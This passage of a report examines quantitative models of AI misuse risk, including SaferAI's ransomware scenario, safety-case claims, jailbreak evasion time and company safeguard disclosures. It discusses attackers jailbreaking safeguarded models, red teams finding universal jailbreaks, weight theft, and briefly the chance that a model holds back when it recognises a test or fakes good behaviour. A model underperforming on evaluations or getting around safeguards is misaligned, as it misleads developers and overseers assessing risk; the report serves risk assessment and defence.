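2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. This is the baseline.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
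5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for annual harm.

The 2025 uplift model covers only novices who spend weeks on an attempt, while SaferAI's scenarios range from amateurs to the best units of major states. SaferAI doesn't calculate the chance of success from the time an attacker spends. Its experts also give estimates for scores that no AI had reached when they were asked, so a developer with a new model can look up the estimates for its score without assembling the panel again.

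### One ransomware scenario, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. The researchers started from all combinations of attacker, target and attack, then dropped the unrealistic ones, the near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make little difference. In one of the nine, a gang of about ten professional criminals with roughly $1 million to spend extorts companies of 75 to 250 employees by stealing their data and then locking it.

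The researchers built the scenario using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts cyber attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the step before, so multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

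For the baseline, the researchers estimated that ten such gangs each make 200 attacks a year and that 6.4% of the attacks succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Of this, $650,000 is the cost of recovery. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay around $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, annual harm is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

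The researchers checked this estimate against what criminals seem to earn. Each gang would take about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which the researchers found plausible. If everyone in the business earned at that rate, worldwide ransoms would total about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis counted in 2024. The check is useful, but it covers only ransoms and not recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage and are based on a survey by a security company.

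The researchers chose two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They tied each factor to one of the two. For example, they tied the chance of getting into the network to BountyBench, and the chance of locking the data to Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles. They concede that neither benchmark fits ransom negotiations well, and that the size of a ransom may not depend on AI at all.

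### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI collected the estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss each other's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. In each round, they estimated ten factors for each of five AIs that could solve successively harder benchmark tasks. Each estimate consisted of four numbers (a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values), so each expert gave 200 numbers per round.

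Some answers suggest that the experts were asked to do too much. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. The researchers also tested whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts probably expressed far too much confidence.

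Repeating the study for the other eight scenarios would have taken months, so SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large.

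The two groups therefore agreed about the success rates but disagreed about the inputs *a* and *D* in equation 7. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Language models trained on the security reports used for the baseline may stay close to it for that reason.

The table shows some of the simulated specialists' estimates for the ransomware scenario. These estimates apply to the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

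| Factor | Without AI | With AI, most likely value | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Chance of moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 45% to 86% |
| Chance of locking the data | 80% | 82% | 69% to 93% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 12% to 63% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $192,000 to $1.14 million |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $279,000 to $1.84 million |

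### From estimates to a distribution

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which other quantities its probability depends on. The arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to annual harm. Entering a particular AI's scores changes every factor at once.

The calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from a distribution fitted to an expert's estimates, multiplies the values to get one possible annual harm, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each draw takes all its factors from the same expert, because people who expect more gangs may also expect the gangs to succeed more often. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 5% chance of success and another expects 20 with a 10% chance. They expect 0.5 and 2 successes, which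 average 1.25. Averaging the factors first would give 15 × 7.5%, or 1.125.

Multiplying the most likely values by hand shows roughly how the parts of the model fit together, but the result isn't reliable. These values put the chance of success across all the steps at about 11%, compared with 6.4% without AI. If each gang still makes 200 attacks a year, annual harm comes to about $240 million, 2.3 times the baseline. But the most likely value of a skewed distribution differs from its average. The most likely number of gangs is 12, while a lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles has an average of about 21. The chances of success at each step have longer tails on the low side, so their averages are below their most likely values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore rejects this method.

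The same rough calculation gives about $470 million for an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, which the researchers call saturation. Such a system was hypothetical in 2025. By July 2026, leading models solved about 93% of Cybench, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, though BountyBench remained far from solved. A mapping from scores to risk is no longer useful once every new model gets the top score, so the panel will have to reconvene for harder tests sooner than one would expect from a method presented as reusable.

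### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The increase was largest for amateurs running invoice fraud by email, where the simulated specialists thought AI already helped write convincing personal messages. Across scenarios, they did not consistently find that AI helped beginners more than experts, or the reverse.

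Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state's best unit. The simulated specialists reasoned that current tools would slow such attackers down or mislead them. An artefact of the method also contributed. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess does not change. The same artefact would have lowered the estimates in the other seven scenarios.

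To find out which factor drives the increase, the researchers gave each one a share of the total change. In a product, the logarithms of the gains add up, so if factor *i* grows by a multiple g_i, its share is:

share_i = ln(g_i) / Σ|ln(g_j)|

In the rough ransomware calculation, the chance of success grows by a factor of 1.71, the number of gangs by 1.2 and the damage by 1.12. On a log scale, these account for 64%, 22% and 14% of the total increase. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, although the number of attacks per attacker was never the largest. The uplift model's fourth assumption allows AI to change only the chance of success, and the researchers' results suggest that a model with that assumption would miss a substantial part of the harm in many cyber scenarios.

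The researchers describe all of these results as illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the relative results, such as which kind of attack to defend against first, are more useful.

### Where safeguards would enter

None of the nine models includes safeguards. The researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have got past a closed model's safeguards or because they are running a modified open model. They note that another factor, B in equation 7, could represent the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they leave it out on the grounds that frontier models can still be jailbroken.

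An analyst who adds a factor for safeguards has to apply it only to the harm that AI adds. In the rough ransomware figures, AI adds $138 million to a baseline of $102 million. If one gang in five got past the safeguards, the added harm would be about $28 million and the total about $130 million. Multiplying the whole $240 million by one fifth would give $48 million, which is less than the $102 million in harm the gangs cause without AI.

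B would also have to differ between scenarios. The amateur in the email-fraud scenario has up to $1,000 and several days, while an espionage unit can pay specialists to look for jailbreaks full time. Safeguards that stop nearly all such amateurs might barely slow the espionage unit. Each scenario already specifies its attacker, so a red team could set its budget to match. A developer would also need to know whether attackers could switch to another company's model or an open one. If they could, keeping them out of its own model would change total harm very little.

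### A shared threshold for cyber risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) builds on SaferAI's method to examine when every company should have to strengthen its safeguards. Companies currently use different rules. When OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in April 2026, it introduced extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored higher on the most relevant test, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold.

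The test is the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack, which no model released before 2026 had completed. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries, and Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The proposed minimum threshold is therefore any completion rate that testers can distinguish from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens per try. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

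The rule has to specify a token budget because models get further with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a developer tests with a small budget, a model could stay below a threshold that it would easily cross for an attacker using a larger one.

A single lucky run can trigger the rule, although its statistical test is meant to prevent this. The test requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, which it is whenever there is at least one success. With one completion in ten tries, the lower end is about 0.25%. Requiring it to exceed 1%, say, would fix the problem, since that takes two completions in ten.

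A model can also fall below the threshold by chance. One that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten tries, and an 8% chance of failing all fifty if it is given fifty. Fixing the number of tries in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient number afterwards, but ten is too few to reliably detect a rare success.

### How much a release condition has to achieve

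The threshold itself doesn't depend on any estimate of harm. The harm model has a separate job, which is to show how far a company would have to restrict access to a model that crosses it. It assigns each way of releasing a model an exposure multiplier, s:

added harm = s × added harm with public access  (10)

Public access through an interface has an s of 1. Restricted access has a lower s, and freely downloadable weights can have a higher one because anyone can copy them and remove the safety training.

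With public access, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year to a baseline of $500 billion. The added harm scales with that baseline, so the exposure that keeps it below the $1 billion reference level also depends on the baseline.

| Annual cyber harm without AI | Added harm with public access | Exposure that keeps it below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
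| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1,000 billion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

These targets are hard to meet. In the earlier example of two independent layers with a permanent ban after 20 tries, 9.5% of attackers got through, which would not meet even the most lenient target in the table.

The multipliers for actual release conditions are the researchers' own assumptions and have no source. Finding the true value of s for a restricted release would require measuring how often identity checks accept false documents, jailbreaks succeed and criminals steal accounts. The researchers therefore treat the percentages as targets for an audit. They are confident only that public access exceeds the reference level for any baseline in the table, and that internal use stays below it. Restricted access could be above or below it.

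About $49.7 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, and the model does not account for defenders using AI against it. If defenders cancelled all of that harm, the remaining $18.3 billion would still put public access far above the reference level. The reference level is harder to defend, because it comes from a California law about single incidents that cause $1 billion in damage, and the model compares it with a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. One billion dollars is also only 0.2% of the estimated baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. A government concerned about catastrophes would learn more from the probability of one very large incident than from this total.

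### Why biology got no number

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same steps to biological misuse but stops before producing a threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe their lower biological threshold in similar terms, as meaningful help to people with limited expertise, but there is no suitable indicator for measuring it. Such an indicator would need to leave room for scores to rise, be accepted by more than one company, and cover the whole project from plan to harm. The cyber range meets all three requirements, or comes close. Among biology tests, written questions about planning leave little room for scores to rise, and a harder test of practical laboratory knowledge covers only part of the work.

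Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole project, but outsiders cannot repeat them and the results are hard to interpret. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 they scored 1.97 times as high, just under the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Its testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model might also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested.

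In the proposed risk model, an attacker has to succeed at every stage of a project, so a very low chance at one stage keeps the total low however much AI improves the others. At present the obstacles are mostly in the practical stages, while the largest measured gains are in planning and information. This is reassuring only if the difficult stages have no alternatives. If an attacker can get through a stage by any of several independent routes, the chance of success there is:

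p = 1 − Π(1 − p_r)  (11)

where p_r is the chance for route *r*. Two routes with a 10% chance each give 19%, so a model that includes only one of them would understate the risk nearly by half. The researchers also expect laboratory automation and biological design software to weaken the practical obstacles over time.

One proposal only describes what a future threshold would look like. Experts would estimate the gain in success at each stage, with ranges, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated gain in overall success exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and if the gain came from the difficult practical stages. If the level were a doubling, a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it would meet the first condition. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates that this requires.

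### Thresholds as probabilities

SaferAI's method produces an amount of harm, but a regulator may only want to know whether risk has crossed a line. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reported on a workshop of 22 experts and compared SaferAI's method with another that is designed for that question. (Both methods' developers were among the writers, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.)

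This other method also uses a Bayesian network, but its network represents the whole system around a type of threat, including attackers, AI capabilities and defences, instead of following one attack from start to finish. It outputs the probability that the threat has crossed a defined risk threshold. A high enough probability would lead to a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

A small invented example shows how a red-team result would enter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards are weak. With weak safeguards, the chance that the threat crosses the threshold is 30%, and with strong ones it is 2%. The overall probability is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%. A red team then finds a universal jailbreak. The analyst would expect that in 90% of tests of weak safeguards and 20% of tests of strong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the safeguards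 are weak rises to:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 53%

The probability of crossing the threshold rises to 16.8%. If the rule called for an audit at 10%, this finding would start one.

The result depends on how likely the analyst thought strong safeguards were to fail the test too. Since the UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, an analyst might put the chance of failure close to 100% for both strong and weak safeguards, and then the finding would hardly change the probability. That seems right, because finding a jailbreak can't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones if testers always find one. The time they needed to find it would be more informative.

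These networks become hard to fill in as they grow. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so the network can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. SaferAI keeps the number of probabilities manageable by giving each factor few dependencies, but this leaves out correlations. Its ten ransomware factors form 45 pairs that could be correlated, and an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

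Jackson and colleagues conclude that the field will need several models for different decisions. Participants worried that scenario models give a lower bound, because they leave out harm from scenarios that nobody modelled. This matters little for ranking defences but is a serious problem for a safety case, which has to show that risk is no higher than T*. Adding up SaferAI's nine scenarios could therefore show that a release is too dangerous, but not that it is safe.

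### Asking for the final figure

Experts can instead estimate the final risk directly, without separate estimates of attempts, persistence or the length of a jailbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for such estimates in the 2025 survey mentioned earlier. The median estimate of the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, which corresponds to at least 300 expected deaths a year. A developer could ask forecasters for the risk without its assistant, with the assistant unrestricted, and with the assistant safeguarded, then subtract the answers to estimate uplift.

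An intermediate approach is to forecast risk conditional on a trial result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Righetti and Halstead that estimates how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled a given additional share of science undergraduates to do a demanding laboratory task. The forecaster then has to judge only how the trial result would translate into real-world risk.

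The argument for asking experts to forecast harm directly is that errors compound when separate estimates are multiplied. Suppose a typical direct forecast is wrong by a factor of five, in either direction. If experts instead estimate ten factors and their errors are independent, the product will be more accurate only if each estimate is typically within a factor of 1.66 of the truth. If all ten errors point the same way, as they will when experts share a mistaken picture of attackers, each estimate has to be within a factor of 1.17. With four factors, the limits are 2.2 and 1.5.

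There is some evidence that multiplying the probabilities of an attack's phases gives inaccurate estimates in practice. In the earlier cyberattack example, the product was about a seventh of the completion rate measured in tests of the whole attack. The phase values came from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, which has different bottlenecks, but other plausible values for the two most important phases raise the product only to about 0.12, a fifth of the measured rate. Workshop participants also doubted that finer models are worthwhile when data are sparse, because such models can look more precise than they are.

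But direct forecasts have failed too. Experts and superforecasters were asked to predict one overall result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the share of novices who would finish the core tasks, and their predictions were up to five times too high. If people misjudge an eight-week experiment with a published design that badly, their estimates of a rare catastrophe deserve little more trust than a number made by multiplying guesses.

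Subtracting one direct forecast from another can also produce a large relative error. In the first worked example, annual harm is 3.90 units with the safeguarded assistant and 2.19 without it, a difference of 1.71. If the two forecasts have independent standard errors of 30%, the difference has a standard error of 1.34. The error would be smaller if the same people made both forecasts and erred in the same direction each time, but a developer could not check whether they did.

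The method of combining forecasts also affects the estimate. If nine in ten forecasters say 0.3% and the rest say 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.27%. Expected harm is an average, so a developer who uses the median in effect ignores the higher forecasts. SaferAI's simulation gives every expert equal weight, as a mean does, and for its human panel a few very high estimates pulled the average above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

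The best argument for splitting a risk estimate into factors is that the developer can then include a safeguard's effect in the calculation. Two forecasters can both say 0.3% when one expects many amateurs with almost no chance of success and the other expects a single capable group. They would disagree completely about what a seven-hour jailbreak implies, but their figures would not show it. With separate factors, the developer can see where the forecasters differ, and can replace a factor when a trial measures it. If a new trial showed that AI doubled success at one step, the developer could put that into SaferAI's model the same day, while a forecaster would have to work out the consequences in their head.

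A developer probably does best to estimate a few factors, such as those in equation 7, and compare their product with a direct forecast of the total. If the two differ tenfold, either the factors leave something out or the forecasters haven't thought about one of them, and either problem is worth finding before a release. SaferAI's nine experts estimated only the factors, so its study can't show how far their product would have been from a direct forecast. Asking each expert for one more number would have added little work to the 200 estimates already requested.

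## Which numbers are measured and which are judged

When a developer estimates each factor separately, outsiders can ask where each number came from. Clymer and colleagues make this easy by setting out their safety case as a tree of claims, numbered C0 to C3, and listing the evidence for each. In the tree, X is a class of risks, such as cyber misuse, and Y is the pathway within that class through which the assistant could help novices.

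| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C0: The assistant doesn't increase risk in class X above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1: It could do so only through pathway Y | Expert assessment of the capability tests |
| C2: With the safeguards in place and the policies followed, risk through Y stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's three policies |
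| C2.2: The evaluations give a conservative forecast of risk one month ahead | The claims numbered C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1: The main red-team test is conservative | The four claims below |
| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what people pursuing Y would ask | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.1.3: The tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the real ones | Only the patching schedule differs, and experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day |
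| C2.2.1.4: Red teamers are more skilled than novices, with competitive resources and good incentives | Hiring criteria, pay, access to resources, no shares in the company, and no training on their requests except through patches |
| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in the test as it will after release | Arguments that hidden goals, poisoned training data and faked good behaviour are implausible |
| C2.2.2: The estimate of time lost to bans is conservative | A skilled and well-paid red team, plus expert adjustments for illegal routes |
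| C2.2.3: The uplift model is conservative | Expert assessment of its six assumptions, and expert assessment of its inputs |
| C2.2.4: The simulation gives an upper bound on risk after a sudden failure | Expert assessment of its three assumptions |
| C2.3: The forecast for one month ahead is below the threshold | "Follows from the definition of the risk threshold" |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place or improve | The developer's commitments, and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

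Expert assessment is the only evidence that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs, and the simulation's assumptions, are conservative. The experts may have good grounds for these judgments, such as trials or incident records. But Clymer and colleagues don't specify what experts would have to show, or how confident they would have to be. Experts have also been badly wrong about similar questions. For Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, they predicted that the AI group would succeed five times as often as it did.

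C2.3 doesn't follow from a definition, because the forecast is calculated and could come out above the threshold. It does follow that risk stays below the threshold if the forecast is below it and the developer corrects problems within the month.

The developer's commitments are the main evidence for C2.1 and C3, but they show only what the developer intends to do. In May 2025 Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on traffic from its contractors until April 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap before then.

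A red team testing the public service during those eleven months would have found the classifiers working. The gap may have added little risk, because contractors are probably few compared with customers and easier to identify. But if one novice in ten had unprotected access, uplift in the worked example would rise to 2.19 units, as it did when one in ten had a private jailbreak, and the red team's result would be the same.

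C3 also depends on nobody stealing the model's weights, the file needed to run the model without its safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argues that theft is a much larger problem than misuse through a company's own service. He adds that even if extremists can't steal the weights, a more sophisticated group could, and might then sell them or store them carelessly. Clymer and colleagues include no input for weight theft, but a 5% chance that the weights were freely available for the whole of a given year would raise expected uplift in the worked example by 0.24 units, to 1.95.

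The tree has eleven claims that need their own evidence, if the uplift model's assumptions and inputs count separately and C2.3 is left to the calculation. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eleven were true would be 57%. C0 could still be true if one of them were false, because a large margin elsewhere might make up for it. But a developer can't tell how much margin it has without looking at the inputs.

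### The inputs one at a time

| Input | Who supplies it | What people can measure | What experts have to judge | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, a | Threat-modelling experts | Misuse that developers and police detect | How many attempts nobody detects, and how many a release would attract | Higher |
| Time invested, T | Threat-modelling experts | How soon volunteers drop out of trials, and how long banned users had kept trying | How long determined attackers persist | Longer |
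| Damage per success, D | Threat-modelling experts | Losses from past incidents, mostly in cyber | The average of a rare and very uneven loss | Higher |
| Success without AI, p_none | Threat-modelling experts | Results of internet-only groups in trials | The step from one task to a whole project, and from volunteers to attackers | Lower |
| Success with unrestricted AI, p_pre | The same experts, using capability tests | Results of AI groups in trials, and benchmark scores | The same steps, plus the gain from newer models | Higher |
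| Requests per day, Q | The same experts, using capability tests | Chat logs from trials | Which requests the safeguards would block | Lower in equation 4, higher in the patching test |
| Evasion time, E(r) | Red team | Hours, prices and success rates | The step from a first success to hundreds of answers, and from specialists to novices | Shorter |
| Time lost to a ban | A separate red team | Time to open a new account legally | Time to open one illegally | Shorter |
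| Response time | The developer | Drills and past incidents | How long a new kind of failure would go unnoticed | Longer |

Laboratories measure evasion time more directly than any other input, but a developer still needs judgment to use the measurements. Response time can also be measured in principle. Anthropic took 19 days to restore Claude Fable 5 after suspending it, but that was a single case and the government was involved.

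Developers' own monitoring comes closest to measuring attempts. Anthropic's (2026) report on the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse, and presents case studies. Case studies confirm that people attempt misuse, but to estimate *a*, a developer would need the number of people who made a full attempt, including those its monitoring missed.

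Measuring p_none is likely to become harder. Jackson and colleagues expect that AI will become part of attackers' ordinary work in ways that aren't obvious, so there will be fewer records of attacks known to have involved no AI. To get a baseline, researchers would then have to recruit volunteers and keep some of them from using AI. That restriction is already difficult to enforce over eight weeks and would be much harder to enforce over a year.

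Jackson and colleagues also suggest that researchers rely on expert judgment partly because their tests are too artificial. Most evaluations compare models under simple, controlled conditions, while a risk model has to account for attackers adapting and people making mistakes. Experts estimate these effects instead, but they struggle to do so without data to calibrate on. An expert's estimate of p_pre is therefore likely to be much better than their estimate of T, because many trials have measured how well people do with AI and hardly anyone has measured how long attackers persist.

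### What a developer can claim with fewer judgments

A developer can avoid some of the judged inputs by making a weaker claim. In the worked example, each of these claims requires everything the claims above it require, plus something more.

| Claim | Additional inputs |
|---|---|
| Getting past the safeguards takes a quarter of a day per answer | E(r), including time lost to bans |
| The safeguards make an attacker's project take 50% longer | Q |
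| The safeguards remove 74% of the uplift | p_none, p_pre and T |
| The safeguarded assistant adds 1.71 units of harm a year | a and D |
| Added harm will stay below the risk threshold | Response time, and the threshold itself |

The relative reduction doesn't depend on a or D, which cancel. The absolute levels of p_none and p_pre don't matter either, as long as the experts get the ratio between them right. Suppose one expert thinks a novice working for a year without AI has a 2% chance of success, and another thinks the chance is 0.02%. Both can accept the 74% if they agree that an unrestricted assistant would quadruple the chance. Trials are better suited to measuring such ratios than absolute chances, because both groups in a trial face the same artificial conditions.

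Even if experts disagree about the ratio, a developer can still give a minimum for the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove. If the assistant doubles the chance of success instead of quadrupling it, the safeguards remove all of the uplift, because attackers lose more from the delay than they gain from the help. If the assistant multiplies the chance by eight, the safeguards remove 63%. They remove at least 56% however large the multiple, as long as the chance of success rises with the square of the time. A developer needs only E(r), Q and the shape of the curve to claim this minimum.

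Claims about absolute harm are much less certain, and more red-teaming doesn't help much. Suppose experts' estimates range from 2 to 50 attempts a year, and the red team has narrowed the evasion time to between 0.2 and 0.3 days per answer. Uplift could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 11.4 units, a 46-fold range. If further testing showed that the evasion time was exactly 0.25 days, the range would be 0.34 to 8.5 units, which is still 25-fold. The remaining disagreement is all about the number of attempts, which red-teaming can't settle. Disagreement about D would widen the range in the same way.

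Strong enough safeguards can make that disagreement irrelevant. If each answer takes half a day or more to get, uplift is zero whether there are 2 attempts a year or 5,000, provided that the release doesn't attract new attackers. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer may not need a quantitative model when safeguards take very little or very much effort to evade, since experts can easily judge whether jailbreaking takes an attacker more time than the assistant saves. The model is most useful between these extremes, where its result also depends most on a and D.

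### Adding up cautious choices

Most of the claims under C2.2 include the word "conservative" or a variant of it. Each cautious choice may add only a small margin, but the total margin grows quickly when the model combines these choices.

Suppose the developer takes the worked example as its best guess and moves six inputs by 10% in the cautious direction: more attempts, more damage, longer attempts, a higher p_pre, a lower p_none and a shorter evasion time. Uplift rises from 1.71 to 3.76 units. With 25% margins it reaches 9.38, which is higher than the best guess of 6.58 for the same assistant without safeguards. At a threshold of 5 units, the 25% margins would lead the developer to reject a release whose expected uplift is about a third of the limit, even though experts would normally consider each margin reasonable.

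If a model regularly rejects acceptable systems, the people who make release decisions may start to ignore it. Clymer and colleagues warn about this kind of "crying wolf" and describe reliable evaluations that aren't highly conservative as an important area for future work. An overcautious model is also bad at detecting change. If it puts every release above the threshold, a developer can't use it to distinguish a slightly risky assistant from a very dangerous one.

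The developer could instead apply caution once, to the total. Suppose uplift is the product of four uncertain factors, as in equation 7 when the jailbroken model keeps all its ability. Each factor has a bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, with a 95th percentile three times its median. A developer that uses the 95th percentile for every factor gets 3⁴, or 81, times the median estimate. If the errors are independent, the 95th percentile of the product is only nine times the median, because all four factors are unlikely to be high at once. The chance that uplift exceeds 81 times the median is then about one in 2,000, so the developer has used roughly the 99.95th percentile instead of the 95th.

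The smaller margin is justified only if the errors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, 81 would be the right figure. The errors are probably partly correlated. SaferAI's simulation reflects some of this dependence because it draws all its values from one expert at a time.

For some inputs, such as Q, neither a high nor a low estimate is always the cautious choice. Setting p_none too low overstates uplift, but it would understate total harm if the developer based its threshold on total harm instead. The right amount of caution also depends on the decision, so a developer could publish its best guess next to its cautious estimate to show readers how much of the cautious figure is margin.

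### What developers publish

A developer can't complete the calculation without a risk threshold stated as harm per year, which requires both a severity and a probability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no such threshold in the safety policies of twelve AI companies. OpenAI's policy roughly defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but didn't state how likely such harm could be before the company would refuse to release a model. If OpenAI accepted a 1% annual chance of an event that killed 1,000 people, its threshold would be 10 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.1 if it accepted a 0.01% chance.

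Stelling and colleagues scored each policy against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Several of the weakest areas were ones that a quantitative safety case would need:

- No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate.
- No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.
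- Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside their own models, such as attackers' growing abilities, which would affect a and p_none.
- No company scored above 50% for explaining why its required safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its limits, and half scored 10% or less.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development, so the low scores don't necessarily show a lack of effort. The criteria are also demanding, and all six researchers did the work while at SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models. They scored what the policies commit to, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic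 has since replaced its policy.

Evidence about particular models is somewhat better. In August 2025, soon after four companies had said their newest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, Stein-Perlman reviewed what they had published about their safeguards. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though "not a full valid safety case". Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards and didn't mention that it used classifiers to block harmful answers. xAI reported that its model answered almost no harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman found this dubious because the model answered direct questions about a chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately chosen narrow but effective safeguards.

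When Anthropic introduced its stricter tier of protections in May 2025, it wrote that it was difficult to identify a quantitative target for the robustness of its safeguards, and that the possibility of AI helping individuals to obtain such weapons was "not yet empirically established". In terms of the uplift model, the company was uncertain about the gap between p_pre and p_none, and so couldn't work out how large E(r) needed to be.

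Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the whole company instead of one model and discusses its safeguards as well as its models' abilities. In the summary of findings, Anthropic rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It also says that its assessments distinguish between the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. The added risk resembles uplift with a p_none that already includes everyone else's AI. The industry-wide assessment matters because each company could add little while all of them together add a lot.

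In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its risk ratings for two of its four threat models, though neither went above "low", according to rud.is. One was the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which changed after the company disclosed the gap in its classifiers. Outsiders can see that the company now thinks the risk was higher than it had believed, but not whether it was 10% or ten times higher. OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from GPT-5.6 has the same problem.

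Verbal ratings may be the more honest choice when the inputs are this uncertain, because a figure like "0.4 expected deaths a year" would look far more precise than the judgments behind it. But a company that rates a risk "very low" must have some view, even if unwritten, about how many people would attempt misuse and how often they would succeed. If it published those views as ranges, outsiders could dispute a particular one. Anthropic does something similar for sabotage by AI models, giving a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the size of effect it prioritises. Because this figure is relative, it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

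### Validating estimates of events that haven't happened

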